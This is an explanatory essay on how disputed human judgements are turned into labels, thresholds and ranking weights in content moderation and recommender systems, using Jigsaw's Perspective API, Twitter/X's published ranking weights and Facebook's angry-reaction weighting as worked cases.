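# Whose judgement counts: disputed human values in recommender systems and content moderation

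## How a human judgement becomes a machine's decision

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a person sees on a website or app, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video. A content moderation system decides which posts may stay up, and on what terms. It combines written rules, people who apply them and, on any large platform, software that applies them to far more posts than people could read. The software in both systems learns from human judgements. A model uses many records of people calling a comment hateful, or watching a video to the end, to predict how people would react to other posts.

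People disagree about these judgements. One reader takes a remark as hate and another takes it as fair criticism, and someone who watched a video to the end may wish she had not. The platform must still decide what to do with the post. It settles the disagreement through a series of decisions about wording, hiring, arithmetic and software, most of which look technical from the outside.

A platform usually runs its recommender and moderation systems on the same posts. It can remove a post, put a warning label on it, show it to fewer people or show it to more. Showing it to fewer people, called demotion, is moderation through ranking, and its effects are hard to predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* simulates one post spreading through a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while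 cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The simulation is deliberately simple, but its result is a reason to treat demotion as a real penalty.

### Choosing a category and finding people to apply it

The best-documented moderation tool is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and public code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built it.

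Every such tool starts from a category, and the choice of category determines which harms count. Jigsaw's project grew from a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a campaign of organised online abuse. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and it built its main category around that effect. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments, had wider concerns. Its moderators also rejected comments as incoherent or unsubstantial, and Jigsaw built separate scores from those tags. The newspaper's standard therefore covers polite comments that add nothing, which are not toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

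The next step is the guideline, the written instructions that annotators follow when they label the examples a model learns from, for instance as "toxic" or "not toxic". Small differences in a guideline matter. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive someone away. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotators' instructions joined the two conditions with "or". An annotator could therefore mark a blunt remark toxic for rudeness alone, even in a forum where everybody is blunt and nobody leaves over it, although the remark would not be toxic under the published definition. The model learned from the labels annotators gave under these instructions.

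Perspective grew partly out of joint work with the Wikimedia Foundation. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a paper from that work, studied personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers tested several phrasings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among annotators. This is a sensible way to get a consistent measure, but it favours questions that people easily agree on, which may not be the ones that matter most to people on the site.

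Someone then has to recruit the annotators. Jigsaw used Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reports that, of the workers who rated a set of 100,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity, 55.6% said they were men and 28.6% said they were women, while the rest gave another answer or none.

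Recruitment also involves a test. Wulczyn and colleagues gave each worker ten questions and removed anyone who scored below 70%, which excluded roughly the worst 2% of contributors. A test needs an answer key, so the researchers judge some comments before any annotator does. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared annotators who identified as African American, as LGBTQ and as neither. Its screening test left out ambiguous comments about African American or LGBTQ people, because including them would have meant deciding the correct answer in advance. The annotators' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity.

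### Five annotators and one comment

Aggregation is the rule that combines several people's labels into one. The most common rule is majority vote. Suppose five annotators read a comment and three call it toxic. Majority vote labels the comment "toxic" and discards the two dissenting labels. A share-based label instead records the fraction who called it toxic, here 3/5, or 0.6.

Now suppose the platform removes every comment that scores above a threshold of 0.7. Assume for simplicity that each model reproduces its training label exactly. A model trained on the majority label scores the comment 1, so the platform removes it, while a model trained on the share scores it 0.6, so it stays up. The annotators, their opinions and the threshold are the same in both cases.

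Replacing a single annotator can change the result again:

| Votes for "toxic" | Majority label | Share-based label | Share-based result at a 0.7 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | toxic | 0.6 | stays up |
| 2 of 5 (one "toxic" voter replaced) | not toxic | 0.4 | stays up |
| 4 of 5 (one dissenter replaced) | toxic | 0.8 | comes down |

A comment's label can easily depend on which annotators are drawn. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, and five are drawn at random. The majority label is "toxic" in about 68% of draws. The share calling it toxic reaches 0.8, enough to remove the comment, in about 34% of draws. So for this comment, the share-based rule depends on chance about as much as the majority rule does. Hiring more annotators greatly reduces the role of chance. With 101 of them, the majority says "toxic" in about 98% of draws. But a larger sample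 doesn't change who was in the pool. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the question of whom to include central to its design. Its classifier predicts each annotator's vote separately and can search for the smallest change to the panel that would reverse a decision.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on two kinds of label. When seven of ten annotators saw a personal attack, the majority label was 1 and the share label was 0.7. Models trained on share labels were much better at ordering comments by how many annotators objected, as expected, because majority labels don't record that number. They were also slightly better at predicting the majority's judgement, so the minority's votes held useful information even for that task. The strongest design scored a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6% of the time with share labels and 95.9% with majority labels.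 Public datasets have since adopted share labels. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, describes the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, an archive of website comments, as the fraction of annotators who chose them.

### From labels to action

A classifier assigns a post to a category or gives it a score. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the labels, and the builder decides which examples to use and in what proportions. Perspective scored one piece of text at a time, without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so a reclaimed slur between friends got the same score as the same words from a hostile stranger.

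The choice of training examples caused Perspective's best-known failure. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw had already checked its annotators' labels for accuracy. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit found that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model associated the identity words themselves with toxicity. This could happen even if every label was correct. Jigsaw's engineers responded by listing 51 identity terms by hand and adding harmless Wikipedia text that contained them. This worked for the listed words but did not settle who should write such a list.

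Testing a classifier also involves choosing whose labels count as correct. Binns and colleagues trained some classifiers on men's toxicity labels and others on women's. The two kinds caught 46% and 47% of the comments that men labelled toxic, and 42% and 43% of those that women labelled toxic. Switching between men's and women's labels changed the result by about four percentage points when the labels were used for testing, but only about one when they were used for training. These gaps are small, and the study used simple models and two broad groups. But a company that tests against only one group's labels would not notice even a large gap.

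The threshold sets a trade-off between over-removal, which is taking down what should stay, and under-removal, which is leaving up what should go, in each case by some stated standard. Over-removal is easy to underestimate because abuse is uncommon. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in about 1% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. At that rate, 100,000 comments would include 1,000 attacks. A classifier that caught 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless comments would flag 900 attacks and 1,980 harmless comments, so more than two-thirds of its removals would be mistakes. If a higher threshold cut the wrongful flags to 198 but caught only 600 attacks, 400 attacks would stay up instead of 100. Technical facts alone can't settle which outcome is better, because that depends on how bad it is to silence someone wrongly compared with leaving someone exposed to abuse.

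People have often set thresholds by habit. Researchers commonly used 0.7 with Perspective, frequently without reporting it. Coral Project's plug-in for news sites, *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, defaulted to 0.8. Neither number meant that 70% or 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the scores correspond neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators. The arithmetic of the five annotators applies to a score that predicts a share of votes, which Perspective's scores did not reliably do.

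A score has no effect until somebody connects it to an action. The Coral plug-in warned the writer and rejected comments above the threshold. The New York Times used scores to help its moderators sort comments faster. Jigsaw's browser extension, Tune, had a dial that let each reader decide how much toxicity to see. It changed only that reader's view and left the comments on the site. Jigsaw advised clients against fully automated moderation, saying that such models will always make some mistakes, but each client decided how to use the scores.

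Rieder and Skop list contestation and redress among the matters that each website had to design for itself. A website had to decide who could appeal, who would hear the appeal, and whether a successful appeal would restore only the post or also change the guideline. Perspective's clients could also send corrected scores back to Jigsaw, where they could become training data. Appeals usually challenge removals. Someone whose post is removed knows that something happened and has a reason to complain, whereas someone driven away by an abusive post may never come back to report it.

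### Perspective's spread and its closure

Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective has more than 1,000 partners, supports 18 languages and is used almost two billion times a day. Hartmann and colleagues give a lower peak of 500 million requests a day, based on a 2021 figure. The New York Times had enough staff to moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles, but with Perspective it tripled the number open to comment, according to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*.

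The scores were also used well beyond comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to evaluate their language models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Jigsaw's head of engineering in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Some of that research used its scores both as labels for a new model and to grade the same model, so any error in the scores counted as a correct answer.

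Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without marking the versions. When researchers rescored an unchanged, standard set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

The service is in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day, cites lower demand for standalone tools of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying it, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Without these, outsiders can show that Perspective scored African-American English as more toxic than other English, but not whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice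 of text caused the difference.

### Ranking, where the label is an action

Ranking goes through similar steps, but the label is usually a recorded action, such as "clicked". Recorded behaviour towards a post, such as liking, replying, sharing or watching, is called engagement. Everyone who uses the feed acts as an annotator without being recruited, and the heaviest users supply the most labels. These annotators receive no guideline, and a person who shares an article to mock it can leave the same record as a person who shares it in admiration.

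Choosing which kind of preference a recommender system should serve means choosing which user actions it predicts. Until 2012 YouTube predicted clicks, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to predicting how long a person would watch. Clicks and viewing time are evidence of revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from their behaviour. Netflix at first predicted the star rating a viewer would give a film, which is closer to a stated preference, or what a person says they want when asked.

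For each user and each candidate post, the model estimates the probability of each action. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and X's documentation describes this design. Changing the weights can change the order of posts even when the predictions of users' behaviour stay the same. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15, and ranks below a post with a 4% chance of each, which scores 0.24. If the weight of a reply is lowered to 1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.08, and the first post ranks higher.

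A feed doesn't need a majority vote, because it can predict a different answer for each user. Some designers would bring other people's judgements back in through bridging, which rewards content when people who usually disagree both approve of it. A feed also doesn't need a threshold for removal, because ranking a post low has much the same effect. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

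The closest thing to an appeal is a button such as "not interested in this tweet". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 ranking formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of such negative feedback. But the button serves the reader, and the author of a demoted post may not even know there is anything to appeal, because reach varies so much by chance.

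### What a split vote can mean

When three annotators label an item "toxic" and two label it "not toxic", they may disagree about a fact, about what the rule means or about what the rule should be, but the labels don't show which.

Some disputes are about facts. Fact-checkers often disagree about whether a news story is true. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professionals were unanimous on only half of the web pages they checked. Perspective's definition also includes a factual prediction, that the comment is likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Both could be true, since abuse could hold the average reader's attention while driving out its targets. But an annotator who has to guess whether "someone" would leave is predicting how other people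 will behave, and evidence could prove that prediction wrong.

Other disputes are about what an agreed rule means. Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, but people can disagree about whether a user breaks that rule by quoting an insult to complain about it. The form that Wulczyn and colleagues gave their annotators listed quoting or reporting an attack as one way a comment could contain one, but they made no further use of the distinction in their study. A clearer guideline could settle such cases.

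Better evidence or clearer guidelines will not settle whether a site should remove rude comments that are true, or let a group exclude views its members find offensive. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral on such questions, because some communities legitimately want a uniform "safe space" and others want as many viewpoints as possible. Somebody has to choose, and people who disagree with the choice can reasonably ask what gives that person the right to make it.

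Recorded actions raise the same three kinds of dispute. When a user scrolls past a news report, people can disagree about whether she saw it (fact), whether scrolling past means she does not want such reports (interpretation), and whether her feed should then show her fewer of them (the rule).

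## The case for ranking by what people do

Defenders of ranking by engagement apply the idea of revealed preference to a feed. They argue that a person's behaviour over thousands of posts is better evidence of what she wants than anything else a platform could collect, though they accept that a single click or skip is ambiguous.

### Why trust behaviour over answers

Data on behaviour is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the reader. X returns 35 posts for a single request, and whatever she does with each of them becomes another label. Asking people is much slower. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues needed a browser extension and more than two weeks of recruiting to question 806 Twitter users about up to twenty tweets at a time. Surveys also reach only the people who agree to answer them,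 and those people may describe themselves too favourably. Someone may say she wants long reports on foreign policy and then spend the evening on cookery videos. Defenders of engagement ranking consider what she watched better evidence of what she wants.

A model trained on behaviour can also give a football fan and someone bored by football different feeds without asking either to explain their tastes, whereas a general rule about what is worth reading would treat them alike. Such models draw on what people have interacted with or posted, and on details such as age, job and location, according to AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026).

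Defenders add that behaviour is hard to fake at scale. Anyone can invent a survey answer, but imitating the daily habits of a million readers takes many accounts and a lot of work. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of X's code from August 2026, also points out that the ranking formula uses the predicted reaction of each viewer, so a thousand coordinated reports do not subtract a fixed amount from a post's score. The reports could still affect the model's training or X's other safety systems. Authors can also get more replies without faking them by writing posts that infuriate people.

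The moral argument is that ranking by what people do avoids paternalism. If an adult keeps choosing celebrity gossip, a platform that hides it for her own good replaces her judgement with its own. Defenders can also point to experiments at Twitter, cited by Milli and colleagues, in which users spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one. Because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, the ranking must have caused the difference. But time spent is close to what the ranking was built to increase, and it would also rise with a feed that people couldn't put down and later regretted.

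Whether this matters depends on how closely people's actions follow their interests. Shirali (2025) states in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that if the time a person gives each item is proportional to the benefit she gets from it, serving her well and maximising her engagement are the same problem. Shirali then models a person for whom time and benefit are not proportional. Her deliberate side decides whether to start on an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues.

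Shirali gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose she plays ten songs on average when she accepts the singer and four when she is offered calm music. A service that maximises songs played has no reason to switch to calm music until she refuses the singer more than 60% of the time, because only then does recommending the singer lead to fewer than four songs on average. Each refusal means giving up music she loves now, so it is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali proves that a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead she needs to plan. This is a mathematical result about idealised users, but it gives defenders of engagement a good reason to want a "not interested" button and to give weight to its use.

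*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) raises two further objections. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, so a system rewarded for accurate prediction will favour them. People's choices also depend on what they have been offered. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, which ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads and found that a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. A download therefore reflected the chart as well as the listener. Even when a reader's behaviour reflects her own wishes well, it gives no information about the wishes of someone the post abuses.

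### What a weight does

Even someone who accepts behaviour as the standard has to decide which behaviour to count. A like, a reply and a report are all actions, and the ranking formula needs a weight for each.

In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter kept them outside the main code because it changed them so often. ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* traces the documented values to a second repository, while the main code sets every weight to zero by default. Twitter also replaced the published values soon after releasing them. In the first version, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The replacement gave a like 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News'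 *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

Take two posts competing for a place in one person's feed. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Ignoring all other actions, the replacement weights give:

A = (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.185

B = (0.5 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.04) = 0.555

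Post B easily outranks post A, although the reader is more than three times as likely to like post A. The table also shows the first 2023 weights and those X published in August 2026, which *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists in full.

| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 0.320 | 1.095 |
| Twitter 2023, replacement | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.555 |
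| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.215 |

Post B ranks first each time, but its lead shrinks. Post A overtakes it when 0.05 + 0.01w is greater than 0.015 + 0.04w, where w is the weight of a reply. This happens when w is below about 1.17, so with a reply weight of 1, the reader sees post A first. The platform can use its data to estimate how likely she is to reply, but not to determine how much a reply should count relative to a like. Somebody at the company makes that value judgement.

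*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's weights apply to the predicted probability of each action. In August 2026 X gave a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. Reports are very rare, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that this reader will report a post takes 0.234 off its score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds. People who concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes had wrongly applied the weights to actual reports and likes.

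According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people perform it. Part of a large weight therefore corrects for the action's rarity. If a reader is ten times as likely to like a post as to reply to it, X's weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like make the two actions contribute equally. The ratio alone therefore doesn't prove that X values replies more than likes. X still has to decide whether rare replies should influence the feed as much as common likes, or more, or less.

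### Where the weights come from

Platforms choose weights partly by experiment. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of the feed that differ in one weight, then compares what the two groups do. Milli and colleagues say that platforms use these tests to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back.

A company that uses A/B tests to set ranking weights still makes a value judgement when it chooses the goal. If the goal is retention over the next month, a test can show whether a reply weight of 5 or 13.5 serves it better, but not whether retention is the right goal or a month is the right period. Sometimes the two versions perform equally well, and the result gives the company no reason to prefer either. Sometimes executives want a different kind of platform and are prepared to lose some engagement to get it, at least for a while.

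### Facebook and the angry face

Facebook made a decision of that last kind in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and articles. He argued that this was better for people's well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

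Engineers had to express "meaningful" in points. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The formula then multiplied these points according to how close the two people were. A long comment counted as meaningful whether it congratulated someone or insulted them.

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The Post drew on leaked documents and interviews with employees. Facebook reasoned that someone who picks an emoji makes slightly more effort than someone who taps "like", and probably cares more. But by 2019 its own data scientists had found that posts attracting many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation,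 toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the Post, Facebook's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

That last result is a problem for the view that engagement data can settle the weights. If people were as active with the angry face at zero as they had been before, activity gave Facebook no reason to prefer the old weight. Facebook chose zero because of what the posts contained, a standard that does not come from revealed preference. A defender of ranking by behaviour can fairly answer that the angry face was always a poor signal. It records that a post made someone angry, but that person may have wanted to read about a scandal or may wish they had never seen it. On this view, Facebook had misread the behaviour and needed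 to interpret it better.

### X and the angry reply

X ran into a similar problem with replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports a study of 715 American users, which concluded that the feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those users' stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of its authors, described a loop in which a post infuriates someone, she replies, and the model learns from her reply to show her more posts like it. Replies made up less than 7% of the interactions in the study, but the ranking weighted them heavily.

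Nikita Bier, who had stepped down as X's head of product earlier that month to become an adviser (Hutchinson, 2026, *Head of Product at X steps down*), answered on 18 August 2026 that this was "no longer true". He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. But he wrote that in July X had given that predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier is the only source for the size of that fall. Engadget's writer saw no such improvement, though one person's feed is weak evidence either way.

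The published code shows a smaller boost than the fifteenfold one Bier described. If a post is original and the reader and poster follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. This makes the weight 20, four times the usual figure.

The boost can still change what people see. Suppose post A comes from a friend of this kind and post B from a stranger. X multiplies strangers' scores by 0.75, so with the August weights B scores 0.161. The boost raises A's score from 0.100 to 0.250, which moves it above B. The reader is still four times as likely to reply to the stranger, but A ranks higher because X has decided that her reply to a friend should count for more.

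The change ranks friends' posts above the stranger's provocation without lowering the provocation's score, so it should do little for a reader whose friends rarely post, or post nothing she would answer. It also weakens the argument from paternalism, because X concluded that one kind of reply was a bad guide to what people should see and adjusted everyone's feed without asking them. Most people may well prefer the result, but X overrode some of their behaviour based on its own view of what that behaviour meant.

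### What X has published

Outsiders can check Bier's claim against the code only because X published far more of it in 2026 than Twitter did in 2023. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk promised in January to release the code, and to do so again every four weeks with notes for developers. The January release showed the general design, in which one large model had replaced almost all of X's hand-written ranking rules. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, quotes X's boast of having "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". On 15 May X added a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end, according to the notes attached to the code, but it still did not publish the numerical weights.

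X released them on 13 August, along with the code that filters posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. According to Slashdot, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. X also began introducing a settings page, "Under the Hood", where users can see whether its ranking systems have affected their posts.

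Outsiders have since been able to track changes in the weights. Mick records in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a weight quoted alone can mislead even when it is correct. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for a predicted "not interested" fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. It grew relative to copying a post's link, whose weight stayed at 20.

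Mick also found a new label for reply bait, meaning posts designed to attract replies. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post with this label. If X gave post B the label, B would keep only its points for likes and fall below A. Mick could only infer that X was probably using the rule, because one of the switches that would turn it on is missing from the public code.

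The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code brings much clarity, because the role of X's Grok AI model in choosing posts remains unclear. The objection still has force now that the weights are public. They show how much X values a predicted reply, but not why the model predicts a reply to one post and not another, which depends on patterns it learned from users' data. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that understanding a feed's effects also requires studying how users and the ranking change each other over time, and releasing code cannot show that.

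### Adding surveys and quality scores

No large platform ranks by engagement alone. Meta's *Ranking and content* gives Facebook's goal as showing people posts they "find valuable", which concerns their opinions as well as their behaviour. A platform can pursue such a goal by using survey answers as another kind of label. It asks a small number of users whether a post was worth seeing, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds that prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight.

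YouTube described a system of this kind in 2021. It asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted watch time as "valued" only when the rating was four or five, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers it had not asked. This partly addresses the complaint that surveys are sparse, but not the problem of flattering answers, which the model would learn to predict along with the sincere ones.

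The survey term also needs a weight. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the reader would call post A worth seeing, and a 30% chance for post B. With the replacement weights of 2023, A overtakes B only if the survey term has a weight above about 1.23. With a lower weight, the survey doesn't change the order of the two posts.

Other designs look for better evidence in behaviour itself. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value, and another that rates recommendations by whether people later come back. X's weights already favour deliberate acts over passive ones. In August each second of predicted viewing time had a weight of 0.004, so it took more than two minutes of it to match a like predicted with certainty. X's feed can also show an occasional survey in the twelfth position.

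Quality scores cover problems that the reader's behaviour doesn't reveal, such as spam or abuse of other people. X runs separate checks that can hide a post or put a warning in front of it, however high its engagement score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, these checks are stricter for strangers' posts, and 26 of them no longer apply once the reader follows the author. The spam filter for recommended posts catches more spam but also mistakenly flags more legitimate posts. X accepts those mistakes when it is recommending a stranger, but not when they would hide posts from someone the reader chose to follow.

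Where the checks do apply, they depend on a definition of spam or abuse that doesn't come from the reader's clicks. X's code also includes a 70% cut, currently switched off, for strangers' posts that draw more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity". The inputs are records of behaviour, but somebody had to decide that the pattern counted as negativity and set the repost threshold at seven.

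## The case for one written rule applied to everyone

X had to define "negativity" before it could penalize it, and any platform that removes or demotes posts needs such definitions. Defenders of a single written rule want the platform to publish its definitions, apply them to every post in the same way, and keep the personal opinions of annotators, reviewers and users out of individual decisions.

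When a company publishes its rule, people can read it and choose their words to comply, or go elsewhere. They can't do that if the outcome depends on which five annotators the company draws. Two people who post the same insult should also get the same decision, even if one has a strict reviewer and the other a lenient one.

A written rule also makes it possible to identify mistakes. If a platform only asks people whether a post offends them, an author whose post is removed can complain that other people would have answered differently, but not that anyone answered wrongly. With a written rule, she can point to the clause and argue that her post doesn't break it. A rule can also protect small groups. If a platform bans slurs against a minority, members of that minority don't have to persuade a majority of annotators, post by post, that a slur is offensive.

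Large platforms already come close to applying one written rule to everyone, because thousands of reviewers have to decide similar cases the same way. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes policies for frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes and reports that platforms largely forbid them to use discretion.

### Two ways to instruct an annotator

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a guideline whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinion. A company that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Many datasets mix the two by giving annotators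 a vague definition and leaving them to fill the gaps, so the labels don't follow one rule or record a clear range of opinion.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 60 crowd workers in the UK, randomly split into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets, chosen because three earlier annotators had split two to one on them. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with a one-sentence definition.

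They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Chance agreement is what random labelling at the same overall rates would give. With two labels, it is the square of one label's share plus the square of the other's. Suppose five annotators, who form ten pairs, label two sets of four posts:

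| Post | Set A: votes for "hateful" | Set A: pairs agreeing | Set B: votes for "hateful" | Set B: pairs agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Average | | 0.8 | | 0.8 |

In set A, half of the 20 votes are "hateful", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. In set B, only two of the 20 votes are "hateful", so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and κ is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Observed agreement is 80% in both sets, but in set B this is because annotators rarely chose "hateful", and no two of them chose it for the same post.

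In the experiment, the descriptive group agreed in 73.9% of pairs, with a κ of 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The prescriptive group agreed in 93.7% of pairs, with a κ of 0.78. The control group's κ was only 0.15, so a one-sentence definition did no better than asking for personal opinions. These results are good evidence that detailed guidelines can make strangers consistent even on difficult posts, although they come from one set of tweets and one country.

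In prescriptive annotation, a low κ signals a problem, because either the annotators misapplied the guideline or the guideline was unclear. In descriptive annotation, the finding may be that people see these posts differently, though a low κ can also come from carelessness. A high κ in prescriptive annotation shows that annotators read the rule alike, but not that they read it as intended or that the rule is a good one.

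### Turning a principle into decisions

A rule against hate needs a lot of detail before reviewers can apply it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads bans direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics are race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age is protected only in combination with another characteristic. Attacks on concepts and institutions are generally allowed, so a user may usually insult a religion but not its believers. Meta also protects migrants and refugees from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons with insects, but allows criticism of immigration policy.

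The exceptions are just as detailed. Users may repeat someone else's slur to condemn it or report on it, and may use slurs about themselves. Meta can allow satire that would otherwise break the rule. It also allows some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up.

Reviewers learn to apply a written rule through training, and changes in that training can change results even when the rule stays the same. Meta estimates how often people see prohibited material by having reviewers label samples. At the end of 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

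To audit its reviewers or its software, a platform compares their decisions with those of experts who know the policy well. The error rate depends on whether the platform divides the mistakes by all posts or only by the posts it removed. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in one quarter, but it had no reason to remove most of that content. If a platform removed 1% of all posts, and 0.1% of all posts were removed by mistake, a tenth of its removals would be wrong.

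Audits and appeals also work better when there is a record of which part of the rule each decision relied on. Annotators usually don't record this, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes storing the relevant guideline with every label.

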